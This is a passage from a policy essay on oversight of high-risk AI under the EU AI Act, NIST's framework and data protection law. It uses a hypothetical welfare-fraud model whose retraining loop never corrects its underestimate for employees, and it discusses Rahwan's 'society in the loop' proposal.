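The United States has a more direct but voluntary provision on expertise in the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in January 2023. Under one of the framework's recommendations, MAP 1.2, the people who work out where and how a system will operate should come from several disciplines, reflect demographic diversity, and include people with knowledge of the field and of users' experience. The organisation should document who took part and give priority to interdisciplinary work.

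This is closer to an argument for mixed teams than anything in Article 14. But a company can ignore it without penalty, or record that a sociologist attended a meeting without acting on anything she said. The framework's wording may also change. In July 2025, the US government's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The phrase about demographic diversity seems a likely candidate for removal, though the call for interdisciplinary work could remain.

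### The rules applied to a welfare-fraud model

Suppose a European city with 20,000 benefit recipients buys a model that estimates each person's chance of having a wrongful claim, whether through fraud or error. Every year, investigators check the 1,000 people with the highest scores, and the software company retrains the model on the results. The model correctly estimates that 20% of self-employed recipients have wrongful claims, but it estimates 5% for employees, when the true figure is also 20%. All 1,000 checks therefore go to self-employed people, and about 200 find a wrongful claim, as the model predicted. Since nobody checks the employees, retraining never corrects the estimate for them.

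The city first has to decide whether the model is high-risk. The Act's list, as SpringLex (2024) reproduces it, includes systems that authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them. The city might argue that it only uses its model to choose whom to investigate. The European Commission's examples of systems outside this category include one that only indicates which person or body should assess an application further. The city could describe a referral to a fraud investigator in the same way.

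The argument looks weak because the referral depends on an estimate that the recipient has done something wrong, and it may lead the city to reclaim money. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, which summarises the Commission's draft guidelines, lists an exception for fraud detection under credit scoring but not under public benefits. Any system on the list that profiles individuals is also high-risk, even if it only does preparatory work for a human decision.

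If the model is high-risk, the duties and powers are as follows:

| Who | What they examine | When | Skills required by law | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | Training data, risks, feedback if the model keeps learning | Before sale and during use | None named | Correct, disable or recall the model |
| City | Effects on fundamental rights; the model's operation | Before first use, then during use | None named | Suspend the model |
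| Overseers in the welfare office | Scores and anomalies | During use | Competence and training for the task | Override a score or stop the model |
| Market surveillance authority | The city's assessment and the company's documents | On notification or suspicion | Technical and legal | Order changes or withdrawal |
| Equality body | Documents held by that authority | When its work requires them | Set by national law | Obtain documents and request tests |
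| Data protection authority | Risks in the use of personal data | Before use if a high risk remains, and after complaints | Data protection | Restrict or ban the processing |
| Benefit recipients | Decisions about themselves | After the city tells them about the model | None | Complain |

Most of these people could do their jobs properly and still miss the loop. The overseers would see that a fifth of the flagged claims were wrongful, as predicted. The market surveillance authority would read documents showing that the model was well calibrated on everyone the city had checked. The software company has the best chance of finding the problem, because Article 10 requires it to identify gaps in its data. The lack of any recent checks on employees is a large gap.

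Investigators could find out whether the model is right by using 50 of their 1,000 checks on randomly chosen employees. They would find two or three wrongful claims if the model were right and about ten if it were wrong. No article expressly requires this test.

The AI Act's compliance deadline makes the problem worse. If the city launched the model in October 2026 and never significantly changed its design, it would have until August 2030 to comply. If the company retrained the model every January, it would produce four new versions before then, assuming retraining doesn't count as a significant change.

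Data protection law already applies to these systems. Mourby (2025), in *The ‘DPIA+’*, explains that organisations must carry out an impact assessment before they process sensitive personal data on a large scale. If the assessment identifies a high risk, they need instructions from the regulator before they go ahead. Mourby argues that the assessment can cover effects on groups and on society, and quotes guidance from the British regulator that supports this reading. But a required assessment can still miss important risks. The British health service published an assessment of its Covid-19 Data Store, whose forecasts were meant to help decide where to send scarce equipment and staff. Mourby found no sign in it that anyone had considered bias in the data.

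Mourby proposes combining the assessment with equality law, which in Britain requires public bodies to actively look for risks of discrimination. That would help with a model like the one in the Dutch welfare scandal, which wrongly labelled people with dual nationality as likely fraudsters. It might not help the self-employed recipients, because British equality law doesn't cover discrimination based on how people earn a living.

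### Society in the loop

The overseers in the welfare office are what engineers call "humans in the loop". In *Society-in-the-Loop*, Rahwan (2017) argued that this kind of oversight suits systems whose goals nobody disputes, such as an autopilot landing a plane safely. A human can catch mistakes and take responsibility for them. For systems that affect many people with conflicting interests, Rahwan wanted to add a "social contract". Society would decide how to trade off different values and who should receive the benefits and burdens, then check whether the system complied.

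One practical obstacle, according to Rahwan, is that lawyers and ethicists can't always state their expectations in a form engineers can build, and engineers can't always describe a system's behaviour in a form others can judge. The welfare example suggests that simple rules may sometimes be enough. Residents might decide that the city should investigate no more than two honest people for each wrongful claim it finds. The hypothetical model leads to 800 investigations of honest people for 200 wrongful claims, or four to one, so it breaks the rule in its first year even though its predictions for the people it flags are correct.

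The public's standards can also shift in response to the system. Rahwan observes that smartphones changed what people accept as private. After five years of algorithmic fraud checks, residents might tolerate five investigations of honest people for each wrongful claim because they had got used to them. Recording the accepted ratio before launch would at least let people see such a change.

Rahwan also saw promise in large public surveys, one of which had already collected more than 30 million decisions about how driverless cars should behave in moral dilemmas. A survey can show what people want, but it gives them no power. Rahwan compared oversight of algorithms to democratic government, where citizens can replace the people in charge. But benefit recipients are a small part of the electorate, and a local election covers everything from schools to rubbish collection, so voting gives them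 little control over one model.

EU law gives recipients few further rights. The city must tell them that it uses the model, and they can complain to the authorities. Data protection law requires organisations to seek the views of the people concerned only "where appropriate". None of these rules would have given Amsterdam's Participation Council the power to pause Smart Check.

Wider participation would take time and money, and people are also worse off when a useful system arrives two years late. Cost was one reason the EU postponed and relaxed its rules. These concerns apply more to long procedures than to measurement, because the test that would expose the welfare model's mistake takes only 5% of the investigators' checks. A city could start with a small, easily reversed trial and hold the longer public debate when deciding whether to expand it.

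Control of the data is a harder problem. The city follows monitoring instructions written by the software company, which may also hold the logs and earlier versions of the model. Without these, the city can't tell whether a rise in wrongful claims came from a change among its residents or from the latest retraining. The AI Act gives regulators access to the company's documents, but a city that wants the logs should require access to them in the purchase contract, because it will have less bargaining power after the sale.
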